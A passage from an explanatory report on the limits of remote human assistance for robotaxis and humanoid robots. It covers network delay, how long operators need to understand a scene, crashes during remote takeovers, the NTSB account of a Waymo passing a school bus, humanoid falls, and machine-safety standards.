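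Waymo and Markey's office also disagree about how much distance matters. Waymo says that its American centres are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay, and that network routes matter far more than geography. Markey's office replies that the overseas delay is two-thirds higher. Both have a point, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A thousand miles therefore adds only about 8 milliseconds, but a 12,000 km route from the Philippines to Arizona adds about 60, which would explain more than half of Waymo's extra 100 milliseconds overseas.

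### Moving and waiting

Research on remote hands is older than research on remote cars. In the 1960s William Ferrell, an engineer at MIT, had people operate a simple manipulator with an artificial delay. They did not learn to move smoothly through it. They made a small move, stopped until they could see the result, and then moved again. They could still work accurately this way, but it took much longer. The total time is roughly

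*time without delay + (number of pauses × delay)*

If a person places a cup in eight careful moves and waits after each one to see the result, a half-second delay would add four seconds. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a similar result for remotely driven ground robots, where longer delays raised completion times but did not significantly worsen the driving. Moving and waiting works for a cup on a table but fails when the object is also moving, such as a pan slipping out of the robot's grip.

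Delay causes more trouble in touch feedback than in a picture, because the force moves the operator's hand. When the robot presses on a table, the operator should feel the table push back. If the push comes late, the operator has already pressed too far. The hand controller then pushes the operator's hand away and the robot lifts off, but the operator still feels the table for a moment. The operator moves back in and the cycle repeats.

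These swings can grow if the returned force is strong enough. A surface pushes back hardest when the hand has pressed furthest in. If that force arrives half a cycle late, the hand has already swung out, and the force drives it further out. With a loop delay of *d* seconds, this happens at a frequency of 1/(2*d*), which is five swings a second for a delay of 100 milliseconds and one a second for 500. Engineers can keep the loop stable by damping it or weakening the force, but then a hard table feels soft.

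Varga and Haidegger, in *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, collect rough delay limits from the literature. Remote surgery needs a force loop of under 10 milliseconds, and precise industrial handling needs a total delay below 50 milliseconds. Care robots, their closest category to a home humanoid, can tolerate up to 500 milliseconds. They judge 5G capable of all three, but they also put its total delay at 10 to 50 milliseconds, which is too slow for a 10-millisecond force loop across the network. A designer can run that loop inside the robot and have the operator set the target, but then the robot's software controls the grip. The 500-millisecond limit for care robots also assumes slow movement, because a hand moving at half a metre per second travels 25 centimetres in that time.

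### Several cameras on one uplink

A remotely controlled robot uploads several video streams and receives only small commands, whereas most people download far more than they upload. Varga and Haidegger estimate that remote driving needs an upload rate of 20 to 80 Mbit/s and industrial handling needs 10 to 50 Mbit/s. They put upload capacity at 50 to 300 Mbit/s for 5G and 8 to 50 Mbit/s for 4G. These are indicative ranges from the literature, not measurements from working robots.

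The capacity available on the road can be much lower. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues give an average of 3 to 8 Mbit/s for remote driving over 4G. Their group in Munich still considers 4G relevant because German 5G coverage is patchy. The best video setting in their experiment used 9 Mbit/s. Four streams at that rate would need 36 Mbit/s, which is within the 5G range but far above the 4G average. Robots on the same mast share its capacity, so five robots with four streams each would need 180 Mbit/s. A home robot on Wi-Fi depends on the household's broadband upload speed.

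Compression can make the video fit the network's capacity, but it makes the operator's work harder. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues had 25 people drive a simulated car through situations such as roadworks and a broken traffic light, with added delay and compressed video. Both increased the drivers' workload and modestly affected their driving. With 300 milliseconds of added delay and video at 2 Mbit/s, drivers stayed within 2 km/h of their speed in the best case. The researchers could not show this at 0.5 Mbit/s. A company with limited network capacity may therefore do better to preserve video quality than to reduce the delay by a few more milliseconds. But the best case already had a delay of 413 milliseconds, so the experiment cannot show how much worse people do than in a car that responds at once.

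Neumeier tested a more selective method, which keeps the lane and any detected objects sharp and blurs everything else. People judged the result good enough for remote driving. But if the robot called for help because its software failed to recognise something, similar software may blur the same thing in the operator's video.

Varga and Haidegger argue that the operator, not the network, is now the main bottleneck. In their small trial, five people used a surgical robot to guide a loop along a wire over a link with less than 20 milliseconds of delay, and performance still varied strongly with experience. The trial did not measure workload. It supports the modest claim that a good network is not enough, but because its communications were near-ideal, it provides little evidence of how often robots outside a laboratory get a good network.

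### Remedies and their limits

A **predictive display** draws the vehicle's estimated current position over the delayed video. *Should Teleoperation Be like Driving in a Car?* (2024) lists it among several ways to make direct control less demanding. The display can calculate the robot's movement from the operator's commands, but those commands contain no information about a child who stepped off the kerb 200 milliseconds ago. Predicting how a wet plate will slide would also be difficult.

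Operators can also send **waypoints**, a series of places for the robot to go, and leave the steering to its software. Motional, Waymo and Zoox let their staff suggest paths this way. The fast control loop stays inside the vehicle, so network delay hardly matters. But the robot needs working perception and control to follow waypoints, so they help a robot that is unsure where to go more than one that has misjudged what is in front of it. An operator could similarly tell a robot hand where to grasp a handle, but this helps little if the hand keeps losing its grip.

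Slowing down is the simplest remedy. Neumeier developed an algorithm that lowers the recommended speed as the delay rises, allowing for braking distance, curves and the vehicle ahead. A lower speed reduces how far the car travels during the delay, but it doesn't protect against a lorry approaching from behind, and a very slow car on a fast road is itself a hazard.

To guard against lost connections, a robot can send the same data over several carriers, and the receiver uses whichever copy arrives first. If two networks each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once 0.01% of the time. In practice, they may share a mast, a cable or a power supply, and a tunnel or a crowded stadium can make both fail. Companies can also restrict remote driving to routes where they have checked the coverage, as Neumeier proposes. This works better for a bus route than for a humanoid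 robot that has to work in any buyer's home.

These network measures don't speed up a slow camera or motor. On the Luxembourg car, even a perfect network would have left about 475 of the 499 milliseconds of delay. Better hardware could remove much of the remaining delay.

### Why advice tolerates more delay

Zoox, Waymo and Motional all argue that network delay matters much less when people only advise the car than when they drive it remotely. Waymo says in its letter that it never uses remote driving because remote driving is so sensitive to delay. The argument is largely right, because when an agent takes several seconds to look at a scene and reply, saving 100 milliseconds on the link changes little, provided that the car can stay safe on its own in the meantime.

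The usefulness of remote advice depends on how long the answer stays true. A closed road may stay closed all day, while a gap in traffic lasts a few seconds. An answer about the gap can go out of date while the remote agent is still thinking, and a faster network would barely help. The car then has to notice the change itself, but it may be unable to do so for a fact it had to ask about. May Mobility's letter lists, under cybersecurity, controls that stop the car from executing expired commands, but it does not specify how soon a command expires.

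Markey's office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has established how much delay makes remote assistance dangerous. It asks whether an old picture contributed when a Waymo acted on an operator's wrong answer and passed a stopped school bus, but offers no evidence that it did. Companies could investigate this by logging how old the operator's picture was when the vehicle acted on each answer, then checking whether older pictures led to more wrong answers. For direct control, the useful measurement is the delay over the full loop from camera to motor on robots moving at work, including the slowest 1% of cases, because an average from a parked car doesn't show how bad the link gets when someone needs it.

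## Whether a person called in without warning can understand the scene

A sharp and prompt picture helps only if the operator can understand what it shows. Much of the research on how people do this began in aviation. Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, gave the standard account in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). It treats the three parts of situational awareness as levels: perception (level 1), understanding (level 2) and foresight (level 3). Each level depends on the one below, so an operator who has not seen a cyclist cannot foresee that she will swerve around a parked van.

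A driver in the car gets much of level 1 without effort. The driver sees depth with two eyes and a moving head, hears a siren or a shout from behind, and feels the car tilt or a tyre press against a kerb. A remote operator usually looks at flat video and gets no physical feedback from the car. Some companies also send sound. Zoox, in a letter quoted by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refers to its operators' "visual or audio information".

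At level 2, the operator is hampered by not having seen the minutes before the call. Someone who drove up the street saw a worker wave traffic round a van and knows that the van has not moved since. An operator who joins now sees the van but cannot tell whether it is parked or waiting to turn. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, found a similar loss of understanding even in people who had been present throughout. Their participants made navigation decisions with help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had let the system decide everything understood the situation less well than those who had decided for themselves, although they had perceived about as much of it.

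Level 3, predicting what will happen next, depends on seeing motion. One frame of video shows where a cyclist is but not how fast she is going, so an operator has to watch for a while before they can predict her path. They also have to predict how the robot will move. A person who has just taken over a humanoid's arm does not yet know how heavy the pan it is holding is, or how far the arm will swing as it stops.

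### How long drivers need

Most takeover experiments put a person in a driving simulator, let the automation drive, and then ask the person to take the wheel. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. Their 520 average takeover times had a mean of 2.7 seconds and ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced one takeover. They responded more slowly when they were holding a phone or tablet or doing a visual task.

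Urgency shortens these times because the driver has to act, but a fast response does not mean the driver understood the road. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people sat in a simulated car at 70 mph with no emergency ahead and took over when they felt ready. The median time was 4.6 seconds for people who had only been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for people who had been reading. The slowest watcher took almost 26 seconds and the slowest reader took 21. If a company gave its operators six seconds because that was the typical time, about half of the readers in this study would have missed the limit.

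Drivers also need time to regain steady control after they take the wheel. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched off the automation in the University of Leeds simulator, either at regular intervals or after the driver had looked away from the road for a while. In both cases drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering, which at 70 mph is more than a kilometre of road. They steered more steadily when they could predict the switch-off. A log that records only the first movement of the wheel would leave out nearly all of this period.

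*How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (Lu, Coster and de Winter, 2017) reports the experiment closest to a remote operator's position. In it, 34 people watched short, tidy animations of a three-lane road on a monitor, without steering. The clips lasted between 1 and 20 seconds, and after each one the participants placed the surrounding cars on a plan of the road and judged their speeds. Their placing of the cars stopped improving at between 7 and 12 seconds, but their judgement of speed, which people need to anticipate what will happen next, was still improving at 20.

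### From the driver's seat to the control desk

These times probably understate how long a remote operator needs to understand a scene. The people in the simulators had only looked away from a road they were already on. A remote operator may never have seen the street, and has to open the session and find the right camera first. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) argue in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators of autonomous vehicles* that remote operators have to understand the scene from a video feed, which in-car research does not capture.

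Other differences favour the operator. Taking calls is the operator's job, so they can train for it and don't have to break off from reading a magazine. Most importantly, the car has usually stopped before the operator joins, so they can look at the scene for thirty seconds if they need to. The 2.7-second average from people facing a crash is therefore a poor figure for planning a remote service, and could be too low or too high.

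Fewer experiments have tested remote operators themselves. The recent remote-driving studies by Neumeier and by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues varied the delay and the picture quality, not how suddenly the driver had to step in. An older field study, *Moonlight in Miami* (2004), is more useful here. Burke, Murphy and colleagues followed a 16-hour disaster drill in which rescue workers sent remotely controlled robots into rubble. The operators spent significantly more time finding out about the state of the robot and its surroundings than moving it. They had trouble fitting the robot's view into their understanding of the site, and made up for it by talking to team members who were there. Cameras have improved a great deal since then, but a stranger's kitchen is more like a collapsed building than a motorway in that the operator cannot assume where anything is.

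### Tesla's remote-control crashes

Better recent evidence comes from operators at work. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Tesla used to redact its crash descriptions, but in May 2026 it released them for 17 crashes. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces these descriptions. A remote operator was driving in two of the crashes.

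In July 2025, a Tesla robotaxi stopped on the right-hand side of a street in Austin and did not continue. The safety monitor, a Tesla employee riding in the car, requested help. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, the remote operator took control, accelerated and turned left. The car crossed towards the other side of the street, climbed the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The monitor had minor injuries but did not go to hospital, according to *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*.

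The second crash happened in January 2026, also in Austin. A monitor asked for help with navigation, and an operator took over while the car was stopped. The operator drove straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the front left wing and tyre.

Both cars therefore had a monitor on board with an ordinary view of the street. Sims reported in *Tesla robotaxis crash within days of Austin pilot launch* that the monitors could trigger the emergency brakes from the passenger seat, while Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* says they were behind the wheel in both crashes. Wherever they sat, the monitors did not prevent the collisions. The rescue robots' operators did better by talking to people on the site, but that takes longer than a car takes to cross a street.

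Tesla's account of a third crash, in Houston in May 2026, includes no monitor. A Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road. While a remote operator was helping it out, the car went onto a grassy slope. The operator continued, and the car hit what Tesla called "a hidden tree stump" at 2 mph. According to Electrek, this was the first report in which Tesla listed the driver as remote.

Two more crashes followed in August, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. The table lists all five and shows in its last column how far each car, at its reported speed, would travel in half a second, roughly the full delay on Provost and colleagues' research car.

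| When and where | What the car hit | Speed | Distance in half a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | Metal fence, after climbing a kerb | 8 mph | 1.8 m |
| January 2026, Austin | Construction barricade | 9 mph | 2.0 m |
| May 2026, Houston | Tree stump on a grassy slope | 2 mph | 45 cm |
| August 2026, Dallas | Parked SUV, in a gap beside a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph | 9 cm |
| August 2026, Austin | Dumpster, in an alley beside a utility pole | 1 mph | 22 cm |

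None of these was an emergency. Every car hit a stationary object at a speed within the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Markey. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical investment newsletter's count of the NHTSA reports, finds that in four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. Those operators did not have to react within a few seconds, so they could have looked at the scene first, and may have done so.

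Delay might explain the barricade incident, since two metres of travel is a lot beside a construction site. It is a weaker explanation in Dallas, where the car moved only nine centimetres in half a second. Misjudged depth or width fits the incidents in the two narrow gaps better. But Tesla's reports do not give causes, and a driver in the seat might not have seen the stump either. An investigator would need the operator's video and command record to tell poor awareness from poor control.

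The crashes also don't establish a failure rate, because Tesla does not publish the number of remote takeovers. Electrek remarks that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the interventions that didn't. Five crashes would be alarming if there had been fifty takeovers, but might be better than ordinary parking if there had been fifty thousand.

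Motorhead also found that none of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox involved a remote operator driving at the time of the crash. That comparison is less informative than it seems, because staff at those companies do not drive the cars. Their mistakes are bad answers, which enter the crash data only if the car then hits something. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) complained in a June letter to NHTSA that the data leave out traffic violations and incidents with school buses. The best-documented remote error of this kind is a wrong answer about a school bus.

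### A wrong answer about a school bus

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, in March 2026. It describes an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, in clear daylight on a dry road. A westbound school bus had stopped in the right lane to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road had no central divider, and Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus when its signals are on.

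An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went past before an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it did the same, and nobody crashed.

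Tesla's operators drove badly after taking control, whereas Waymo's agent could not control the car but gave it a wrong answer, which it acted on without any fault in its driving. These errors need different safeguards. A low speed limit, a faster link or more driving practice would reduce the harm from a clumsy takeover, but would not help with a false statement about a bus. Sensors that detect obstacles do not help much with that either, because the danger was that a child might step out, and the road in front of the Waymo may have been clear until that moment.

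The mistake was one of perception, the lowest of Endsley's levels. The agent only had to say whether lights were flashing. The NTSB has not determined the cause or reported what the agent had on the screen. Perhaps the bus was small in the picture, or a frame caught the lights between flashes. Four passing cars may also have made it look as though the bus was not loading, though that is a guess.

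Markey's office asked whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an old picture. The NTSB's account makes both explanations less likely. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines, and Markey's office had criticised the lack of American licences among Waymo's overseas staff. The bus's stop arms were still out after the agent answered, so a picture a few seconds old would probably have shown them out too.

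Five drivers with a full view of the road also passed that bus. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says that Waymo performs better around school buses than human drivers do, and cites more than 10,000 human violations a year in the Austin district. He may well be right about drivers, but that is no defence of the remote assistance, because the car had stopped correctly and then drove off after consulting a person.

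### Whether the software could have refused

All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but Waymo's did not in the bus case. The reason probably applies to the other companies' software too. The software can reject an answer only if it has grounds to think the answer is wrong, and it sent the question because it was unsure.

Some arithmetic with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus is signalling at 70%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "no", the chance becomes

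*0.7 × 0.02 ÷ (0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.98) ≈ 4.5%*

A car programmed to go when the risk is below 5% would go. The more reliable the agents usually are, the more one wrong answer outweighs the camera evidence. Waymo has not published how its software weighs an agent's answer, and its method may be quite different, but any system that learns from people's answers has to let those answers change its estimate.

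The bus case shows that the software does not always catch dangerous advice, though a single case cannot show how often it fails. It remains plausible that the software catches dangerous advice that data from the car's own sensors can contradict.

It is also possible that the car would have driven on anyway. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described a defect that let cars stop for a school bus and then set off again before the bus had switched off its lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating the software on November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the January incident. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA had since opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified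 came after the fix, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which stresses that the query is not a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

So the software can misjudge school buses with no human involved. We don't know how much remote agents' answers contributed to the incidents. Waymo's logs could show whether an agent answered a question before each incident, and what the software estimated before and after the answer.

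### Giving the operator the missing minutes

The obvious remedy is to show the operator the last several seconds of video before they have to act. A replay shows whether the van has moved and whether lights are flashing, which may not be clear from a single frame. The experiment by Lu, Coster and de Winter suggests that about ten seconds of video would be enough to grasp the rough layout of a scene, but it used ordinary clips and did not test whether a replay improves a takeover.

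Research on people who return to a screen after an interruption is less encouraging. *Recovery from interruptions to a dynamic monitoring task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared two aids for people monitoring a display of moving aircraft. One replayed the missed period at high speed, and the other listed the changes in a table. People liked the replay, but it helped them much less than the table did, because they still had to find the important event in it themselves. This suggests giving a robot's remote operator a short list beside the video, such as "stopped 14 seconds ago" and "stop arm out". But the robot's software would write that list, so if the software has misread the scene, the operator starts with the same mistake.

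An early warning has better support. In *Beyond mere take-over requests* (2019), Lu, Zhang and colleagues had 41 people ride in a simulated automated car that approached zebra crossings. In one condition, the car alerted them to watch the road 12 seconds before the crossing, then requested a takeover 7 seconds later if pedestrians were crossing. In the other, it gave only the takeover request. With the early alert, people looked up, responded faster to the request and kept a larger margin from the pedestrians. But when the early alert came and the takeover request did not, people braked later than when both came, because they had learned to wait for the second signal. A robotaxi service could alert an operator when a car approaches roadworks, provided that the operator's training does not teach the same habit.

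Companies could also require more evidence before the vehicle moves than before it stays put, since a wrong "yes" about a school bus causes only a short wait, while a wrong "no" may kill a child. In the invented example, a second "no" from an independent agent would cut the remaining risk from 4.5% to about 0.1%. The real gain would be smaller if both agents looked at the same poor picture, because their answers would not be independent. The second agent needs another camera angle or a later view, and the bus will often have left by then, which is a good outcome here.

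For direct control, the equivalent is to lock the controls for the first ten seconds or so while the operator looks around. The delay does little harm when a car has stopped in a quiet street, but it is too long when a pan is sliding out of a humanoid's grip.

Endsley developed a way to measure whether these remedies work. The experimenter freezes a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator what was where, what it meant and what was about to happen, then compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation. A company could do this with recordings of its own past calls. Operators would join each recording without warning, some with a replay or a list of changes and some without, and the company would score their awareness after 5, 10, 20 and 40 seconds, along with the share of wrong answers and wrong first moves. For home robots, the recordings should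 include cases where a person or pet was outside the camera's view, because an operator who doesn't know they are there has no reason to look for them.

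## Failures that end before a remote person can act

An operator who needs ten seconds to take in a scene cannot help with a failure that lasts one second. A remote person can prevent harm only if

*time from first visible sign to harm > detection + link delay both ways + human decision + robot response*

Detection ends when the software or a watching operator notices the sign. Robot response is the time the motors take to carry out the command. Passing this test is not enough, because the person must also choose an action that works.

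The test favours operators who watch all the time, because they might see a cable on the floor several seconds before the robot trips over it. An on-call operator usually joins only after the robot has tripped.

### A falling humanoid

A standing humanoid behaves roughly like an inverted pendulum, a weight on top of a stick that pivots at the floor. If the weight is 0.9 m up, the time constant of the fall is √(height ÷ gravity) = √(0.9 ÷ 9.81), or about 0.3 seconds. Once the fall is under way, the lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.3 seconds, until the robot is leaning far over.

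The table shows the fall of a robot that starts at rest with a 5-degree lean and makes no correction. The last column shows how far out it would have to plant a foot at that moment to come to rest above that foot.

| Time | Lean | Distance to the foot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 5° | 8 cm |
| 0.25 s | 7° | 18 cm |
| 0.5 s | 13° | 41 cm |
| 0.75 s | 30° | 93 cm |
| 1.0 s | 66° | Out of reach |
| 1.1 s | On the ground | – |

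The robot tilts past 57 degrees after about 0.95 seconds, but recovery becomes impossible well before then. Software that reacts within 0.05 seconds and needs 0.3 seconds to step can save the robot with a 25 cm step.

Waymo's median link delays range from 0.15 to 0.25 seconds each way, which adds up to 0.3 to 0.5 seconds for a round trip. The shortest average takeover time in the studies that Zhang, de Winter and colleagues collected was 0.7 seconds. A remote person's command would then arrive after 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, when the robot is on the ground or nearly there. Even if the person expected the fall and pressed a button in a quarter of a second, the robot would have to step at least 1.3 m, which is further than its legs can reach.

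A real robot would fall about 15% more slowly than this model if its mass were spread evenly along its height, and faster if it were shoved, but tests on real designs give similar times. *Standing Tall* (Prabhakaran, Grizzle and Mungai, 2025) describes pushing Digit, a 1.6 m humanoid, while it stood still. In simulation, the software took 0.42 seconds on average to predict a fall, which left 1.17 seconds before the robot went down. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.29 to 0.70 seconds of warning, with few false alarms, for a walking Unitree G1 humanoid. Another setting gave 1.22 seconds but wrongly flagged 4.1% of stable states. At 50 checks a second, that is about two false alarms a second, far too many to send to a person.

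An operator who was already watching might just have time to react within Digit's 1.17 seconds, but nobody could manually steer the coordinated whole-body movement needed for recovery in the fraction of a second left. The operator could at most press a button to start a recovery program, which the software can start itself. When it did so in the simulations, Digit stayed up in 97% of the cases that would otherwise have ended in a fall.

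### An arm at close range

Suppose a robot's arm is moving at 1 m/s towards a person 0.3 m away. It will reach them in 0.3 seconds. The link delay is at least that long, so a stop command would come too late even if the operator reacted instantly. If the operator takes 0.7 seconds to respond, the person would have to be at least 1.0 to 1.2 m away, plus the arm's braking distance, for the arm to stop in time.

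Factories handle this problem with distance. ISO 13855, an international standard for machine safeguards, turns the time a machine needs to stop into a separation distance. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, an explanation by a maker of safety equipment, gives the 2024 formula:

*S = (K × T) + DDS + Z*

*S* is the separation distance. *K* is a person's approach speed, 1.6 m/s for walking and 2 m/s for a reaching arm. *T* is the time the whole system takes to respond and stop. *DDS* allows for how far someone can reach past the safeguard, and *Z* covers things like measurement error and weakening brakes. If the machine moves and nobody knows which direction the person will come from, the formula adds a term for the distance the hazard travels.

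Suppose the robot's own sensors and controller take 0.1 seconds to respond and the arm takes another 0.1 seconds to brake. In that time a walking person covers 32 cm and the arm covers 15 cm, so the two must start at least 47 cm apart, plus allowances for reach and error. If a remote person replaces the controller, with a loop of 1.0 to 1.2 seconds, the required distance grows to 2.8 to 3.3 m, which is larger than many kitchens.

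Even this is optimistic about the remote person. Engineers measuring *T* have to use the slowest of ten results, and human response times vary widely. The slowest attentive driver in Eriksson and Stanton's simulator took almost 26 seconds to take over, long enough for a walking person to cover more than 40 m.

ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for installing industrial robots, incorporates earlier rules for robots that share space with people. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, lists two relevant methods. Speed and separation monitoring keeps recalculating the necessary distance between the person and the robot as they move. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can push or hit.

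Neither standard was written for machines that can fall over. ISO 13855 excludes risks from "gravity falls" from its scope (ISO, 2024). A 1.6 m tall robot that falls can hit someone about 1.6 m from its feet, however quickly its arms stop.

### Failures sorted by speed

The times below are rough calculations for typical cases.

| Failure | From first sign to harm | Can a remote person prevent it? |
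|---|---|---|
| Fingers crush a glass | About 0.01 s | No |
| Arm or leg hits someone close by | About 0.3 s | No |
| Robot drops a load | 0.4 s after release, longer if the load slips first | Only during a slow slip |
| Robot falls | About 1 s | Only by spotting the cause beforehand |
| Robot walks towards someone 3 m away | About 3 s | Only if already watching |
| Robot leaves a hob on | Minutes | Yes, if someone finds out |

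Sudden limb movements have caused the best-documented injuries. In November 2025 a robot kicked a five-year-old girl in the face at a science museum in Xiangyang, China, and she lost four teeth. The robot, made by Unitree, was rehearsing a show that had not yet opened to the public, as 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026) reported. An employee was controlling the robot with a remote, according to City News Service's *5-Year-Old Girl Loses 4 Teeth After Robot Kicks Her*, and the museum said the employee had misjudged the safe distance. The employee was close by, and this mistake caused the injury.

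In March 2026, a Unitree humanoid in Shaanxi province was performing spins and kicks inside a cordon when its arm hit a boy's face. Handlers rushed in afterwards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot’s Dance Demo In China Turns Chaotic* (2026). In June, a G1 in Xinjiang kicked a boy in the stomach during a show. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* reports his mother's complaint that staff were slow to react. They may well have been, but a person across the stage can't react in time to stop a kick, and a remote operator in another city is even less able to.

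In Shaoxing in September, a robot kicked the controller out of an engineer's hand a few seconds after he started its routine, according to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026). He dodged another movement before he got the controller back. If a stop button is on a device that the robot can knock away, the robot needs another way to stop.

Falls are also common, even in demonstrations that makers have prepared. Unitree's new H2-X lost part of a leg after a failed side flip in October (Global Times, *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo*, 2026). A G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd and hit a man in the nose as it thrashed on the ground. The man, apparently its operator, had tried to catch it (Landymore, *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose*).

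These incidents became known mostly because someone filmed a show, so they can't be used to estimate how often humanoids hurt people. A robot that folds laundry doesn't need to do flying kicks, but it does move its arms near people and can fall.

Whether a remote person can prevent damage from a crushed object, a dropped load or a forgotten hob depends on how quickly the damage happens. A robot finger closing at 5 cm per second moves half a millimetre in a hundredth of a second, which may be enough to crack a thin glass. A pan dropped from a 0.9 m worktop lands in 0.43 seconds. If the pan first slips slowly for several seconds, an operator who is already connected may have time to tell the robot to put it down, but an on-call operator probably will not.

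In Chengdu in February 2026, a 1.6 m humanoid left its planned path, moved towards the crowd and knocked over an elderly spectator, according to 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026). The report does not give the timing, but if the robot was moving at walking speed, someone watching with a stop button might have had a few seconds to press it.

Remote help is best suited to failures like a hob left on. The operator has plenty of time to look round the kitchen, check whether anything is burning and have the robot turn off the hob. But someone has to learn of the problem first, and a robot that has registered the cooking as finished will not send a request for help.

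How much protection a remote person adds therefore depends on how often each kind of failure happens. A maker could find out by timing every injury, breakage and near miss in its own recordings, from the first visible sign to the harm, and comparing those times with the slowest responses in its operator logs.

### What has to run on board

Software on the robot has to control balance and decide when to stop balancing and fall as gently as possible. *SafeFall* uses a predictor that runs in under half a millisecond. When it predicts an unavoidable fall, a second program takes control and brings the robot down on its stronger parts. In more than 5,000 simulated falls, this cut the average peak contact force by 68% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk.

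The improvement on a real G1 was smaller. Meng and colleagues measured a 22% lower peak impulse (force added up over a short time) than when the robot damped its joints, which is a better comparison than a robot that keeps trying to walk as it falls. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat floors, so stairs remain a problem. It also learned to protect the robot's head and hands but not people nearby, so an elbow thrown out to break the fall could hit someone.

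Force limits have to run on board for the same reason balance control does. According to *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026), 1X has given NEO's hands touch sensing and force control. These let the hand ease its grip without waiting for a person.

Motor limits do little to make a fall safer, however, because gravity supplies the energy. An arm with 3 kg of moving mass carries 1.5 joules at 1 m/s, while a 30 kg robot releases about 265 joules when its center of mass drops 0.9 m. Low weight and soft surfaces help more. According to Smartmania, NEO weighs 30 kg and has a soft body in a knitted suit.

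The third requirement is a protective stop, which the robot's own safety system triggers when someone comes too close. ISO 10218-2 covers these stops, emergency stops and speed limits (iTeh Standards, *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*). A humanoid cannot stop by cutting power to its motors, as factory robots usually do, because it would fall over. The stop must also override human commands. In Xiangyang, a system that blocked kicks while anyone was within reach of the robot's leg could have protected the girl from the operator's mistake.

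Distance and slow movement make these failures easier to handle. A Chinese amusement park manager told 中国新闻周刊 that his park bans large, fast movements when robots interact with children, and clears the crowd before any big move. He also said that such precautions depend entirely on each operator's conscience, since the industry has no common standard. A home robot has no crowd to clear, so its software has to slow the robot down when people approach.

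### Limiting the aftermath

A remote person who is too late to prevent the first injury may still prevent the next one. The robot in Shaanxi failed to detect the boy and continued its routine, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026). Another robot fell at a school sports day in Xinjiang and kept kicking. In both cases, a stop command one or two seconds later could still have helped. On-board software should be able to stop a fallen robot from kicking sooner than a remote person can, which makes the remote person a backup in that case.

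Remote operators are more useful when the next step requires judgement. If a robot has fallen on someone, it may need to lift its weight off or stay completely still, depending on where it landed. An operator can ask the person what hurts, call an ambulance and explain to a frightened relative how to switch the robot off. A photograph in *The Best Robot Fails From the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games* (Novak, 2026) shows a humanoid that hit an obstacle and caught fire after a 100-metre race in Beijing in August. If a similar fire started in an empty house, a remote operator might be the only person able to call the fire brigade.

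Remote help depends on equipment that may not survive an accident. A fall can break the cameras or the radio, and a robot that loses all power cannot send a request. The service would have to treat a sudden loss of contact with a robot as an alarm, and have a phone number for someone who can get to the house.

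## Whether people who seldom intervene stay able to

A slow failure gives a remote operator time to act, but the operator must be paying attention and still know what to do. Attention fades within a single shift, though a night's sleep may restore it. Skill fades over months without practice, and sleep does not bring it back.

### Attention during a watch

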